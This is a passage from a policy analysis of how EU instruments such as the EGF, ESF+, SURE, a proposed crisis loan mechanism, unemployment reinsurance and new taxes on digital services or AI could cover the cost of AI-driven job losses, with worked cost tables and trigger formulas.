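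By 2024, governments were using less than a fifth of the EGF's money each year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). They cut its annual budget from €186 million to €30 million at 2018 prices, or about €35 million today. At the cost per worker in the Van Hool case, €35 million would help about 10,600 people. The 5-point reference shock would put 11 million people out of work, and helping them all would cost about €36 billion, roughly a thousand times the EGF's annual budget.

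More money alone might not fix the fund. Demand was weak partly because unemployment was near a record low, but the procedure is also long for a sum most governments could raise on their own.

In February 2026 the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to let the EGF help people before they lose their jobs, according to EUbusiness' *Provisional agreement to support EU workers at risk of losing their jobs* (2026). Suppose an insurer plans to replace 300 claims clerks with software over the next year. Under the current rules, the fund can help them only after they are dismissed. The amendment would let them start training while still employed. A call center that works for the insurer could also join the application if the insurer agreed. The new rules would apply only until the end of 2027, when the EGF expires. The June draft of the next budget, in the Council of the European Union's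 *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), lists no separate successor.

Earlier help would suit AI-driven job losses better, because a firm usually knows about a software project long before it cuts jobs. But the threshold of 200 dismissals suits factory closures. If 100 small accounting firms each stopped hiring trainees, nobody would be dismissed, so no government could apply for help.

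### The European Social Fund Plus

The European Social Fund Plus (ESF+) is about 400 times larger than the EGF. It has about €99 billion for 2021–2027, or €14 billion a year, and pays grants for training, job-search help, hiring subsidies and support for poor households. Each country receives a fixed amount and agrees with the Commission in advance how to spend it. A government can ask to change its program, but it gets no extra money when unemployment rises.

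This rigidity affects the whole EU budget. The European Commission reports that the EU had assigned more than 90% of its 2021–2027 budget and pandemic fund to particular purposes or countries in advance. When the budget began, only 1.2% of it, about €15 billion over seven years, was free for any unexpected need. Governments met later crises mostly by moving money out of existing programs, which often required new laws.

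Wahl explains that from 2028, each government would write a single plan to replace its separate EU programs for regions, farming, fisheries and migration. ESF+ money would go into the same plan. The June draft reserves for social objectives at least 14% of what remains in the new fund after subtracting the minimum amounts for farming and fisheries and the money from a separate climate fund. That comes to roughly €65–70 billion over seven years, or €9–10 billion a year at 2025 prices. Governments could spend more.

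Parliament wants to keep a separate European Social Fund of €124 billion, or about €18 billion a year, according to *The future EU budget enters a decisive phase of negotiations* by EURoma, a network that promotes the use of EU funds for Roma inclusion. Parliament will struggle to get that much. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026) reports that Costa's November draft set the overall budget at 0.97% of national income, excluding the cost of the pandemic debt, compared with the 1.11% governments agreed on in 2020.

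A single plan would let a government move money from a road to a training program with one request. The Commission would have three months to assess the change, and the Council would have to approve it. Each plan would also reserve 5% of its money, excluding protected farm support, for crises before a mid-term review and another 5% from 2031. Each reserve would total about €22 billion across the EU, enough to cover just over a month of the 5-point shock at its full cost.

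Each country could draw on these reserves only through its own plan, so Italy could not use what Denmark had left over. After a serious flood or epidemic, a country could also ask for money from a common EU reserve of about €15 billion, but job losses would not qualify. The only other common grants available to it would come from a €6.4 billion reserve, which has to cover all kinds of new needs for seven years.

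The sharing rules also favor poor regions, while many of the office jobs that AI might replace are in rich ones. Under the June draft, the EU would pay up to 85% of a project's cost in less developed regions but at most 40% in the most developed. If Lombardy spent €10 million retraining 1,000 clerks from Milan, Italy would have to pay at least €6 million. A government whose tax revenue had just collapsed might have to turn down EU money because it could not pay its share.

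### A second SURE

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a "SURE 2.0" to protect jobs and production in threatened industries. It cites a Commission estimate that Europe had been losing 27,000 manufacturing jobs a month for two years. It also warns that AI alone could cause a larger unemployment shock than the one that followed the financial crisis. EU unemployment rose by about four percentage points between 2008 and 2013, so a larger shock would come close to the 5-point reference shock or exceed it. ETUC doesn't estimate how likely this is.

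The Council could adopt a second SURE by qualified majority under Article 122, the treaty's emergency article. The first SURE took almost seven months from proposal to first loan, mainly because all 27 governments had to sign guarantees. A second could probably pay out faster, because the Commission could now back the loans with the headroom under the EU's revenue ceiling instead, as it does for defense loans. The Council would have to decide whether the loans could pay for unemployment benefits and retraining, which the original SURE did not cover.

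The bigger problem is that job-retention schemes are meant for temporary falls in demand. If the insurer's software does the work of 300 clerks, paying 60% of each clerk's €40,000 wage to keep them would cost €7.2 million a year, and the insurer still wouldn't need them when the subsidy ended.

Keeping people in such jobs can also hold back firms that want to hire. The economists Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's scheme saved jobs during the recession after 2008, but that the effect disappeared soon after the payments ended. They also found that the scheme slowed hiring at more productive firms in the same area by keeping workers in weak ones.

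Still, a second SURE could be useful in the first year. Nobody would know at first which jobs would come back, especially if AI adoption coincided with a recession, and a short subsidy would give governments time to find out. Governments can also tie the subsidy to training. Since 2024 Germany has paid part of employees' wages while they retrain for a different job at the same company. A company qualifies only if at least a fifth of its workforce, or a tenth in smaller firms, needs new skills because of structural change, and it normally pays for the courses. EU loans for schemes like this would fit an AI shock better than loans for ordinary furloughs, but they would help only people whose employer still had work for them.

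### The proposed crisis mechanism

The crisis mechanism would be much larger. The June draft allows loans totalling €350 billion at 2025 prices, or €395 billion at current prices, over 2028–2034. Governments could activate it "in the event of a severe crisis, severe hardship or serious threat thereof". They could spend the money only on dealing with the consequences of the crisis, but the draft does not limit them to particular measures, so they could presumably use it for unemployment benefits.

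The Council could activate it by qualified majority once Parliament had consented. The Council would also have to take into account "any possible guidance" from the European Council, where national leaders normally decide by consensus. No leader could formally veto the loans, but one who objected could try to delay the Council's vote by insisting that leaders discuss them first.

The wording suits an AI shock in some ways. A "serious threat" of hardship is enough, so governments would not have to wait until millions had lost their jobs. They would also not have to show that the shock was beyond a country's control, as the financial assistance part of Article 122 requires. But the draft sets no unemployment rate that would trigger the mechanism. If job losses built up slowly over three years, a majority would have to agree at some point that an ordinary downturn had become a severe crisis.

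Governments would guarantee the loans by raising the EU's revenue ceiling by 0.25% of national income, or about €50 billion a year. If the Commission lent the whole €395 billion at 3% interest and borrowers repaid it in equal parts over ten years, they would owe about €51 billion in the first year, slightly more than the guarantee. Repaying over 30 years would reduce the first-year bill to €25 billion. The guarantee is therefore large enough as long as the loans run for well over ten years.

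Governments can already create temporary loan programs under Article 122, so the mechanism's main advantage is that its guarantee would be in place before a crisis. Spielberger and Howarth, in *Joint borrowing moves from crisis tool to budget feature*, describe it as a structural facility that governments could use in repeated crises. They add that it would give Parliament a say, which Article 122 does not. This would make the decision more democratic, and possibly slower. Parliament is unlikely to object to the principle, since it complained in its *EP resolution on the proposal for a Council regulation* (2026) that the present budget "quickly proved its inadequacy" in a series of crises.

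The mechanism does not exist yet. In the June draft, the whole paragraph on it is in square brackets, which mark points still open for negotiation. Most of the sums in the draft are also bracketed. Leaders must first agree on the seven-year budget, and all 27 countries must then ratify the higher revenue ceiling. After the failed summit in November, Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) described serious doubt about a deal by the end of the year. Even with a deal, the mechanism could not lend before 2028.

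Removing the loan mechanism would not help governments cut the budget, because the loans lie outside the spending limits and would cost contributors nothing unless a borrower defaulted. The net payers object to the borrowing itself. In August Germany and five allies rejected further common debt, according to The Irish Times' *Germany and 'frugal' allies signal budget compromise but reject further EU borrowing* (2026). Wahl reports that Merz had ruled out new European debt in May, "if only for constitutional reasons". But Germany has accepted loans for defense, and this mechanism would have a fixed limit and an end date, like the pandemic fund that Germany's Constitutional Court accepted.

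Governments would have to apply to Catalyst Europe, the proposed loan fund for investment, by January 31, 2028, so it would be of little use in a later labor shock.

### How much of the cost the tools could cover

The table compares each tool with the yearly cost of the three reference shocks once unemployment has reached its new level. It shows grants, which arrive every year, as a share of that cost. For the loans, which are one-off totals, it shows how long they would last if governments borrowed the full cost.

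| Tool | Money available | 2-point shock (€90bn a year) | 5-point shock (€220bn a year) | 10-point shock (€440bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGF (grants) | €35m a year | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| ESF+ at its present size (grants) | €14bn a year | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Social fund that Parliament wants (grants) | €18bn a year | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Second SURE of the same size (loans) | €100bn once | 1.1 years | 5 months | under 3 months |
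| Crisis mechanism (loans) | €395bn once | 4.4 years | 1.8 years | 11 months |

The ESF+ rows overstate how much money would be available for newly unemployed people, because the fund already pays for other things. A government that moved all of it to them would have to stop helping those who were already out of work or poor.

The loans would last longer than the table suggests if the shock built up gradually. In the 5-point shock, governments would pay about €330 billion over the first three years, so the crisis mechanism could cover those years and about three months of the fourth. The money would last almost six years in the 2-point shock but only about two years and four months in the 10-point shock. In every case, it would run out sooner if a war, epidemic or energy crisis had already used up part of it.

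Germany and other countries that can borrow cheaply would probably not apply, which would leave more for the rest. If half of the 11 million job losses fell on Italy, Spain and Greece, those three would need about €150 billion over three years and just under €100 billion a year afterwards. The mechanism could lend them these amounts for between five and six years. The June draft sets no limit on what a few large countries may borrow. If governments added the rule they used for SURE, which capped the three largest borrowers at 60% of the money, the loans to these three countries would last just under four years.

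But loans only postpone the cost of benefits, because countries have to repay them. If the Commission could borrow one percentage point more cheaply than the countries it lent to, lending the full €395 billion would save them about €4 billion a year in interest, less than 2% of the annual cost of the 5-point shock. The loans would be worth much more to a country that private investors had stopped lending to, because without the loans it might have to cut benefits immediately. In that case they would serve much the same purpose as the eurozone's rescue fund, which has slightly more money available, but they would also be open to Poland, Romania and the other EU countries outside the euro.

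### Retraining and wage insurance

If many of the jobs will not come back, governments could spend more on moving people into different work. The economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programs. On average, the programs had little effect on employment in the first year but more after two or three years. Training had larger long-run effects than job-search help. In a shock that lasts three years, a training course that starts in the first year might therefore do little for employment until near the end.

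Evidence from the United States on retraining workers whose jobs have gone for good is encouraging. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied workers who applied for a federal retraining program after losing their jobs to foreign competition. Applications went largely by chance to either lenient or strict officials, so Hyman could compare similar workers with and without help. Those who got into the program gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained, but earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years than they otherwise would have. The yearly gain had almost disappeared by the end of that period.

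These studies mostly compare people who received help with people who did not, and the comparison can mislead when jobs are scarce. In a large French experiment, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that job-search help got some young graduates into work partly at the expense of other job seekers in the same area. If 50,000 former office workers in Milan competed for 10,000 vacancies, better training would mostly change who got the jobs. Retraining works best when employers cannot find enough people, as in nursing or the skilled trades, and does much less if the whole economy has too little demand for labor.

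It is also hard to know what to train people for. Social Europe's *AI’s Impact on Europe’s Job Market* (2025) recommends teaching broad skills that AI is less likely to replace, including interpersonal and creative ones, rather than only how to use AI. It cites nursing and plumbing as relatively safe jobs. Becoming a nurse takes about three years in most of Europe, so a 50-year-old payroll clerk who retrained as one would need an income for that long as well as a place on a course.

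Wage insurance helps people who take a new job at lower pay. The American retraining program offered it to workers aged 50 or over, paying half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The three economists estimate that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. A Canadian trial in the 1990s, which also supplemented the pay of displaced workers who found new jobs, had a much smaller effect.

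If a European clerk who earned €40,000 takes a job at €30,000, wage insurance would cost the state €5,000 a year. The state would also lose about €3,700 a year in taxes and contributions, at the EU's average tax rate on labor. The total of €8,700 is less than half of the €20,000 assumed here as the cost of each unemployed person. But the state gains nothing for its €5,000 if the clerk would have taken the job anyway, and wage insurance cannot help if there is no job to take.

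### A fund for AI job losses

Two proposals would create EU support specifically for workers affected by AI. Social Europe calls for an "AI Social Compact", tied to the European Social Fund, that would give displaced workers income support and retraining, possibly by expanding the EGF. Coakley (2026), in *How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition*, wants the 2028–2034 budget to reserve money for AI-related labor market changes. The money would pay for training and help people in exposed professions change careers, alongside social benefits that apply across member states. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how much money would be needed.

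Retraining half of the people who lost their jobs in the 5-point shock would cost €55 billion, or about €18 billion a year over three years. That is almost exactly the yearly size of the social fund Parliament wants. EU grants could realistically cover much of the retraining, but only if governments roughly doubled that fund or dropped most of its planned work. National governments would still have to cover the €220 billion a year in benefits and lost revenue.

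Coakley expects AI to take over tasks gradually and make jobs insecure long before it eliminates them. That is an argument for a permanent fund, because the EGF requires a mass layoff and the crisis mechanism requires a severe crisis, so both could miss a slow decline in hiring. A fixed budget line would be available from the start but, like ESF+, would not grow as unemployment rose.

A fund only for AI job losses would also have to decide which losses AI had caused. Economists with data on whole countries still cannot separate the effects of AI and the economic slowdown on young workers. An official in Athens would have even less evidence for separating the causes if a travel agency closed because its customers had started booking through an AI agent, the economy was weak and its rent had gone up. Governments could avoid the problem by helping anyone who loses a job in a large shock, whatever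 the cause, as the EGF already does after a mass layoff.

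## A permanent unemployment reinsurance and how to pay for it

Under unemployment reinsurance, national systems insure workers, and an EU fund supports those systems when unemployment rises well above its usual level. Such a fund would avoid two weaknesses of the EU's existing tools, because its payments would grow with the number of people out of work and no official would have to prove that AI had caused the job losses.

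### From the Marjolin report to a shelved promise

The idea is older than the euro. In 1975 a group of experts under the French economist Robert Marjolin told the Commission what a monetary union would need. According to Fischer and colleagues, the group proposed a European fund that would pay every unemployed person the same fixed allowance. National systems could top up the allowance, and employers and workers would finance the fund through contributions. In the long run a single European system would replace the national ones.

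Governments created the euro without such a fund. The debt crisis revived interest in one, and the French, German and Italian finance ministers all published positions in 2014 and 2015. Governments also rejected the Commission's narrower 2018 proposal to lend euro countries money for public investment if their unemployment rate had risen by at least one percentage point.

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the Commission, told the European Parliament that Europe needed a reinsurance scheme for "heavy external shocks". Valero reported in *EU Unemployment Reinsurance Scheme Falls Off Commission’s Radar* that by March 2021 the Commission had left the scheme out of its plan for social policy. SURE, the pandemic loan program for job-retention schemes, was already running, and the Commission wanted to move from supporting incomes to helping people find work. Southern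 governments had mostly favored reinsurance, while northern ones thought national labor markets differed too much. Germany's current coalition agreement rules out a European unemployment scheme.

### Three ways to share the cost

Marjolin's basic benefit is the most ambitious design. A European fund might, for example, pay each newly unemployed person €600 a month for six months, and national governments could top this up under their own laws. The fund would pay out in good years and bad, without any vote. But governments would first have to agree on who qualifies, how much they get and for how long, and their systems differ widely. In 2022, 57% of Germans who had been unemployed for less than a year received benefits, compared with 28% of Italians, 13% of Poles and 7% of Romanians. A fund that used German eligibility rules would greatly expand coverage in Romania, while one that used Romanian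 rules would help almost nobody.

Reinsurance with grants avoids that negotiation because the fund pays governments and leaves national benefits unchanged. A 2015 study from the think tank CEPS compared 18 automatic schemes, four of which work this way. These four differ mainly in what triggers a payment and how they limit repeated use.

| Scheme | When it pays | Do frequent users pay higher premiums? | Do past payments raise later premiums? |
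|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy Day | Short-term unemployment is at least 1 point above its ten-year average | No | Yes |
| Rainy Day (two versions, one of which can borrow) | Unemployment is at least 0.1 points above its ten-year average | Yes | Yes |
| Reinsurance of national benefits | Unemployment is more than 2 points above its average | Yes | No |

A fund could also lend. In 2018 Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, suggested one that would lend to national unemployment insurers in a recession and be repaid afterwards. Loans are easier for net payers to accept, but the country with the job losses still bears the cost.

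Fischer and colleagues propose two schemes. In the one they prefer, a country would receive money automatically once its unemployment rate rose one percentage point above its long-term level. A fall in hours worked could also trigger payments, so that countries whose firms cut hours instead of jobs would not lose out. If governments rejected automatic payments, they could try a scheme like SURE, in which they would vote on each payout. Members would ideally pay into the fund in advance, in proportion to GDP or payrolls, and the fund could borrow against those contributions in a crisis.

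In either version, governments could spend the money on benefits, short-time work or retraining. That freedom would matter in an AI shock because many people would need a new occupation. The voting version would work less well, because a government that didn't want to pay could argue that something other than AI, such as bad national policy, had caused the unemployment.

### What the American system shows

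The United States has shared the cost of unemployment between states and the federal government since 1935. Each state runs its own system and pays for it mainly through a tax on employers. The federal government charges employers a further 6% on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $420 a year, but cuts this by 90%, to $42, in states that follow its rules. Every state has a system because without one, its employers would pay ten times as much federal tax as those in neighboring states.

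When a US state's unemployment fund runs out, the federal government lends the state money. If the state does not repay in time, its employers' federal tax rises by $21 per worker for each further year. The penalty is mild because the tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, a limit Congress last raised more than 40 years ago. Amounts fixed in euros would lose value in the same way in an EU scheme, and governments would have to renegotiate the deal to raise them.

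The federal government also pays half the cost of longer benefits when a state's unemployment rises. But states have a lot of say over the trigger, and even a marked rise in unemployment often fails to set it off. In deep recessions, Congress has created emergency programs instead. In 2020 it added $600 a week to state benefits, and President Trump later authorized a smaller supplement. The share of unemployed Americans receiving benefits rose from 28% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, then fell to 25% by 2022.

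The automatic part of the American system does much less than people tend to think. In a severe crisis, most of the help comes from Congress, which can borrow and spend by majority vote. The EU has no legislature that can do this to fund grants, so a reliable trigger matters more there.

### How a trigger would work

A simple grant formula is enough to show the main difficulty:

payment = €10,000 × labor force × (unemployment rate − average of the previous five years − 2 points)

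The fund pays nothing when the part in brackets is zero or negative. Suppose a country has 30 million workers and its unemployment rate jumps from a steady 8% to 13% and stays there.

| Year | Unemployment rate | Average of previous five years | Rate at which payments start | People above that rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 8% | 10% | 900,000 | €9bn |
| 2 | 13% | 9% | 11% | 600,000 | €6bn |
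| 3 | 13% | 10% | 12% | 300,000 | €3bn |
| 4 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 0 | €0 |

The average catches up with the new unemployment rate, so no country can draw money forever. But in the fourth year the fund has stopped paying, even though 1.5 million more people are still out of work than before the shock. If each of them costs the state €20,000 a year, the country has spent €120 billion over the four years and received €18 billion from the fund.

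With a ten-year average and a one-point threshold, the same country would receive much more, €12 billion in the first year and €54 billion over eight years. Stormy Day could pay less than its ten-year average suggests, because it counts only short-term unemployment. Laid-off clerks would drop out of the figure that triggers the payments after looking for work for a year.

Countries would also receive less in a gradual shock than in a sudden one, because the average would already be rising while people lost their jobs. The next table applies the five-year formula to the three reference shocks. It assumes that unemployment was steady beforehand, rises evenly in every country for three years and then stays high.

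| Shock | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Share of the six-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | 0% |
| 5 points | €0 | €7bn | €33bn | €33bn | €11bn | €0 | 9% |
| 10 points | €0 | €59bn | €110bn | €110bn | €66bn | €22bn | 19% |

No country receives anything in the first year, even in the largest shock, and the 2-point shock never triggers a payment. Since each shock hits every country equally, the fund would mostly return members' own money. It would spread the cost over time, which governments with good credit can do themselves.

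An uneven shock is a better test of how the scheme shares costs between countries. If half of the 11 million job losses in the 5-point shock fell on Italy, Spain and Greece, those three would receive about €90 billion over six years, and all other members together would receive about €11 billion. With premiums in proportion to national income, the three would pay in about €23 billion. Their net gain would be roughly €67 billion, or about 15% of what unemployment would cost them over the period. Germany would have a net loss of about €22 billion, or less than 0.1% of its GDP a year.

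Changing the formula cannot remove the conflict between limiting transfers and helping countries through a lasting shock. If the fund ignored the years after the shock when calculating the average, it would keep paying until unemployment fell, and the net payers would finance another country's unemployed indefinitely. As a compromise, the fund might phase out support for benefits but keep a smaller grant for retraining, which ends when people finish their courses.

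### Moral hazard

Opponents say reinsurance would create a "transfer union", in which strong economies permanently pay for weak ones. They also fear moral hazard. A government might put off an unpopular reform of its hiring rules if other countries shared the cost of its unemployment. It might also cut its own benefits and leave the fund to fill the gap.

Fischer and colleagues warn that the American system risks cuts of this kind through a "race to the bottom" between states. In Florida, 29% of the unemployed received benefits in 2006. The share rose to half in 2009, when federal emergency programs were running, then fell to 11% by 2015. Federal money may not have caused the fall, since Florida's politicians had their own reasons to tighten the rules, but it did not prevent it.

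The threshold is the best defense against the first kind of moral hazard. Under the five-year formula, a government pays the whole cost of the first two percentage points of extra unemployment. Above that, it receives €10,000 for each unemployed person, who costs it about €20,000, so it still loses money on everyone who stays out of work. In Romania, though, an unemployed person costs the state only about €6,000 to €8,500, so the government would make money from a flat €10,000 payment. The payment would therefore have to vary with national wages or benefits.

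Comparing each country with its own past also prevents countries from receiving payments just because their unemployment is chronically high. Spain's rate of 10.3% is among the highest in the EU, but it averaged roughly 12% from 2021 to 2025, so it would have to pass 14% before the fund paid anything. Finland averaged about 8% and was at 10.5% in October 2026, so it would probably qualify for a small payment today, even though its government is one of the frugal ones. Italy, Spain and Greece would get less under this rule than in the uneven example above, because their unemployment has been falling.

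Experience rating charges frequent users higher premiums, as a car insurer does after an accident. A clawback goes further by recovering past payouts through a country's later premiums. If a country received €18 billion and paid an extra €900 million a year for 20 years, it would repay the full amount, so the grant would in effect be an interest-free loan. Net payers might like that, but member states would share almost none of the expense.

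Some researchers would also require minimum national standards for benefits and job-search help, so that governments could not cut their own systems at the fund's expense. Fischer and colleagues want such standards but would not make payments strictly conditional on them, because that might keep money from the unemployed when they need it. Experience in the United States gives some support to both positions. States improved their systems in return for large federal grants, and many tightened them again when the grants ended.

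Published simulations are fairly favorable to reinsurance. Mathias Dolls applied a scheme with a one-point unemployment trigger to past recessions in the euro area. Fischer and colleagues report that it would have absorbed an average of 18% of income losses in deep recessions, partly through sharing between countries and partly by spreading each country's costs over time. With the unemployment trigger, 14 countries could have received payments. With a trigger of a 1% fall in total hours worked, all 19 countries then in the euro could have received one in 2020. No country would have been a permanent payer or recipient between 2000 and 2021.

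Those results answer the "transfer union" objection for ordinary recessions, which hit countries at different times and then end. Germany had high unemployment in the early 2000s, when Spain was booming, and after 2008 their positions reversed. An AI shock might not alternate between countries in this way. If Italy and Greece lost office jobs for good while Sweden and Luxembourg gained from AI, we could learn little from the historical record about who would pay. Moral hazard would be less of a worry in the first years, when governments could have done little to stop the technology from arriving. By the fifth year, a country's unemployment would depend much more on its government's retraining and tax policies, so it is reasonable for support to shrink.

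### What the premiums would cost

National premiums are the simplest way to pay. If every country paid 0.1% of its national income, the fund would collect about €20 billion a year, including about €5 billion from Germany. Five years of premiums would cover everything the fund would pay under the five-year formula in the 5-point shock, whether the shock was even or uneven. Covering the 10-point shock would take about 18 years of premiums.

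Premiums based on payrolls would be a poor choice for an AI shock, since the fund's income would shrink as jobs disappeared. National income would be a steadier base, especially if profits were growing. But if the shock began before the fund had built up reserves, the fund would have to borrow, and governments would again argue about common debt. They would also have to agree on whether to run the fund through the EU budget, whose uses are limited by the EU treaties, or through a separate treaty like the one that set up the eurozone's rescue fund.

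### New taxes for the EU

EU taxes could replace some of the premiums, but only if governments also raised the spending ceiling or cut other spending. They are already discussing several new taxes for the 2028–2034 budget. The table's estimates for the Commission's original package come from Eunews (2025), and those for Parliament's suggested taxes come mostly from *EU taxes on digital services, gambling, crypto could yield up to €11* (Bertuzzi and Vasques, 2026).

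| Source of revenue | Proposed by | Estimated yield a year | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncollected electronic waste | Commission | €15bn | National budgets |
| Tobacco duty | Commission | €11.2bn | National budgets |
| Carbon permits | Commission | €9.6bn | National budgets, which would give up part of this income |
| Contribution from large companies | Commission | €6.8bn | Companies with turnover above €100m |
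| Carbon charge on imports | Commission | €1.4bn | Importers of carbon-heavy goods |
| Digital levy | Parliament, then Costa | €5–5.9bn | Large online platforms, and Ireland indirectly |
| Online gambling | Parliament | €1.9bn | Betting sites, many of them in Malta |
| Crypto-assets | Parliament | €1–4bn | Traders, whose location is hard to establish |

The two largest sources would take money from national treasuries, so they are close to ordinary national contributions. FEPS's *New own resources for the EU budget*, a brief from a center-left think tank, predicts that they will be the hardest to get approved and the import charge the easiest. Vasques reports in *EU leaders to hold talks on common budget at Brussels summit* that the frugal governments, especially Sweden, are wary of the new revenue sources because they think rich countries would pay too large a share.

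The corporate contribution, CORE, would be a yearly lump sum that rises in steps with a company's turnover, according to RegFollower. Companies in the same turnover band would pay the same amount whatever their profits, so a supermarket chain with thin margins could owe as much as a software company with high ones. A foreign firm would pay only if it had a permanent establishment in the EU. Germany and the Netherlands opposed CORE at the Nicosia summit in April 2026, where Merz said the Commission lacked "the legal basis" for it, Agence Europe reported.

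In November Costa replaced CORE with a digital levy in his budget proposal. Companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million and EU digital revenue above €50 million would pay 3% on income from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. The levy could raise about €5.9 billion a year (Stanciuc 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*). This amount is under 3% of the yearly cost of the 5-point shock, but more than a quarter of what a 0.1% premium would raise.

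Kitson (2026) reports in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* that Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support such a tax and Germany is open to it, while Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant. Ireland has the most to lose because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Suppose one of them books €1 billion of European advertising revenue in Dublin. It would owe the EU €30 million. If it could deduct that from its taxable profits, Ireland, which taxes large companies at 15%, would lose €4.5 million in revenue. The bigger danger for Ireland is that companies would have less reason to be in Dublin if the EU taxed them based on where their users live.

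CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has an obvious interest in opposing digital taxes, but its objection deserves some attention. It says platforms pass national digital taxes on to the European businesses that sell and advertise through them. France, Italy and Spain already have such taxes, and Costa's levy would be added to them.

Retaliation from the United States could cost more than the levy brings in. In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with Washington, President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries that tax American technology firms in this way (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The State Department repeated its opposition during the November summit. The EU sells the United States more than €500 billion of goods a year, so losing just over 1% of those sales would cost exporters as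 much revenue as the levy would raise. The threat may be partly a bluff, since France, Italy and Spain still collect their national taxes despite earlier threats, but a government that ignored it during mass unemployment would risk further job losses at exporting firms.

### Taxing AI itself

Costa's levy would miss most of the money that firms save by replacing workers with AI. It would cover only advertising, marketplaces and sales of user data, so if an insurer spent €10 million on AI agents instead of claims clerks, the AI company would owe nothing on the sale. Even if the levy covered that sale, it would raise only €300,000 at a rate of 3%, while the clerks' wages had yielded about €3.7 million in taxes and contributions.

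*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the alternatives, including taxes on profits, AI services and specific inputs such as computing power or electricity. It identifies three possible purposes for such taxes: discouraging harm, redistributing gains and paying for oversight. For an unemployment fund, the main question is how much of each tax base the EU could tax.

If AI makes a few companies very rich, their profits are the natural thing to tax. A tax on unusually high profits would in theory not discourage ordinary investment. But the leading AI companies are mostly American and can sell to European customers from the United States. Their profits would probably be harder to tax than those of the energy companies the EU levied in 2022, which had refineries and gas fields in Europe.

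A tax on AI services is harder to escape, because governments can charge it where the customer is. VAT already taxes these services to some extent. Most firms reclaim the VAT they pay on software, but banks and insurers mostly cannot, since their own services are exempt. At Germany's 19% rate, a German insurer might pay €1.9 million on a €10 million AI subscription, about half of what the state lost when the clerks were laid off. A separate tax could also cover firms that reclaim VAT. Employers and their customers would bear part of it, and European companies would pay more for AI than their competitors abroad.

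The main obstacle is defining the taxable service. Office software, search engines and accounting programs all contain AI, and a supplier that sells AI as part of a package can choose how much of the price to attribute to it. Taxing the amount of text a model processes would avoid this problem, but it would tax a translated menu and a legal opinion equally if they were the same length.

Electricity and computing power are easier to measure, though officials would still have to separate AI from everything else a data center does. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce ordinary search results should count, since those results can later help train a model. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. In Europe, such a tax would raise revenue from places that host data centers, such as Dublin, Frankfurt and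 the Nordic countries, rather than places where people had lost jobs. Companies could also move the computing abroad with little noticeable effect on the insurer.

Taxing automation could also be justified even without a budget shortfall. Falk and Tsoukalas, whose work Faivre and Cen cite, argue that a firm that lays people off ignores the sales other firms lose when those people spend less. A tax would make the firm take that loss into account. It might slow the shock as well as help pay for it. But if only one country adopted such a tax, its firms could lose customers to competitors elsewhere, and the EU as a whole would face the same problem if the rest of the world didn't adopt one.

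A broader digital tax could raise more. *Why Europe's next long-term budget must fix its revenue model*, an op-ed in The Parliament Magazine, cites a study that the op-ed's author commissioned, which estimates that a 5% levy on e-commerce, digital advertising and cloud services would raise €37.5 billion a year. That would cover the whole premium in the example above, with €17 billion left over. The levy would also capture some AI use, because many firms buy AI through cloud providers. But the estimate implies €750 billion of taxable sales, a lot of them ordinary online shopping, so many of the people paying would be consumers, including the unemployed. Washington would presumably object more strongly too.

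### Where the 2026 talks stand

New own resources need unanimity, so Ireland alone could block the digital levy, and Malta alone could block the gambling tax. Governments that wanted a tax could try enhanced cooperation instead, but the eleven that chose that route for a financial transaction tax in 2013 have never managed to introduce it.

In June 2026 leaders asked Ireland, which was about to take over the chair of the Council, for an "ambitious and balanced" package of new revenue by October, Romano's *Budget* reports. Costa said he needed new resources for a deal in December. After the first day of the November summit, von der Leyen said the digital tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). On December 2 Ireland's EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, called the tax "self-defeating" and vowed to oppose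 it, Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) reports. Ireland is responsible for brokering the compromise but is also the leading opponent of its main new tax.

Even a deal this month would not create the levy immediately. Under Costa's plan, the necessary law would go back to ministers in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). He expects new and existing revenue sources together to raise about €60 billion a year, and national contributions would still rise from 0.80% to 0.82% of national income on average.

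Governments want to use that money to hold down their contributions while the EU repays its pandemic debt. None of it is set aside for unemployment, so a reinsurance fund would have to compete with both aims or find another source. Financing the fund through national premiums would avoid the dispute over taxing American companies, but each finance minister would see exactly how much their country was paying.

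## Whether voters would accept paying for other countries' job losses

The best evidence suggests that many voters in the net-payer countries would pay for unemployment elsewhere if the scheme came with conditions, though politicians there often assume they never would. However, researchers collected this evidence in 2018, when hardly anybody was campaigning for or against the idea.

### What people chose in 2018

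*Unemployment risk-sharing in the EU* (Burgoon, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 19,500 people in 13 member states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. Each person saw three pairs of imaginary EU schemes to support national unemployment benefits, picked one from each pair and rated all six.

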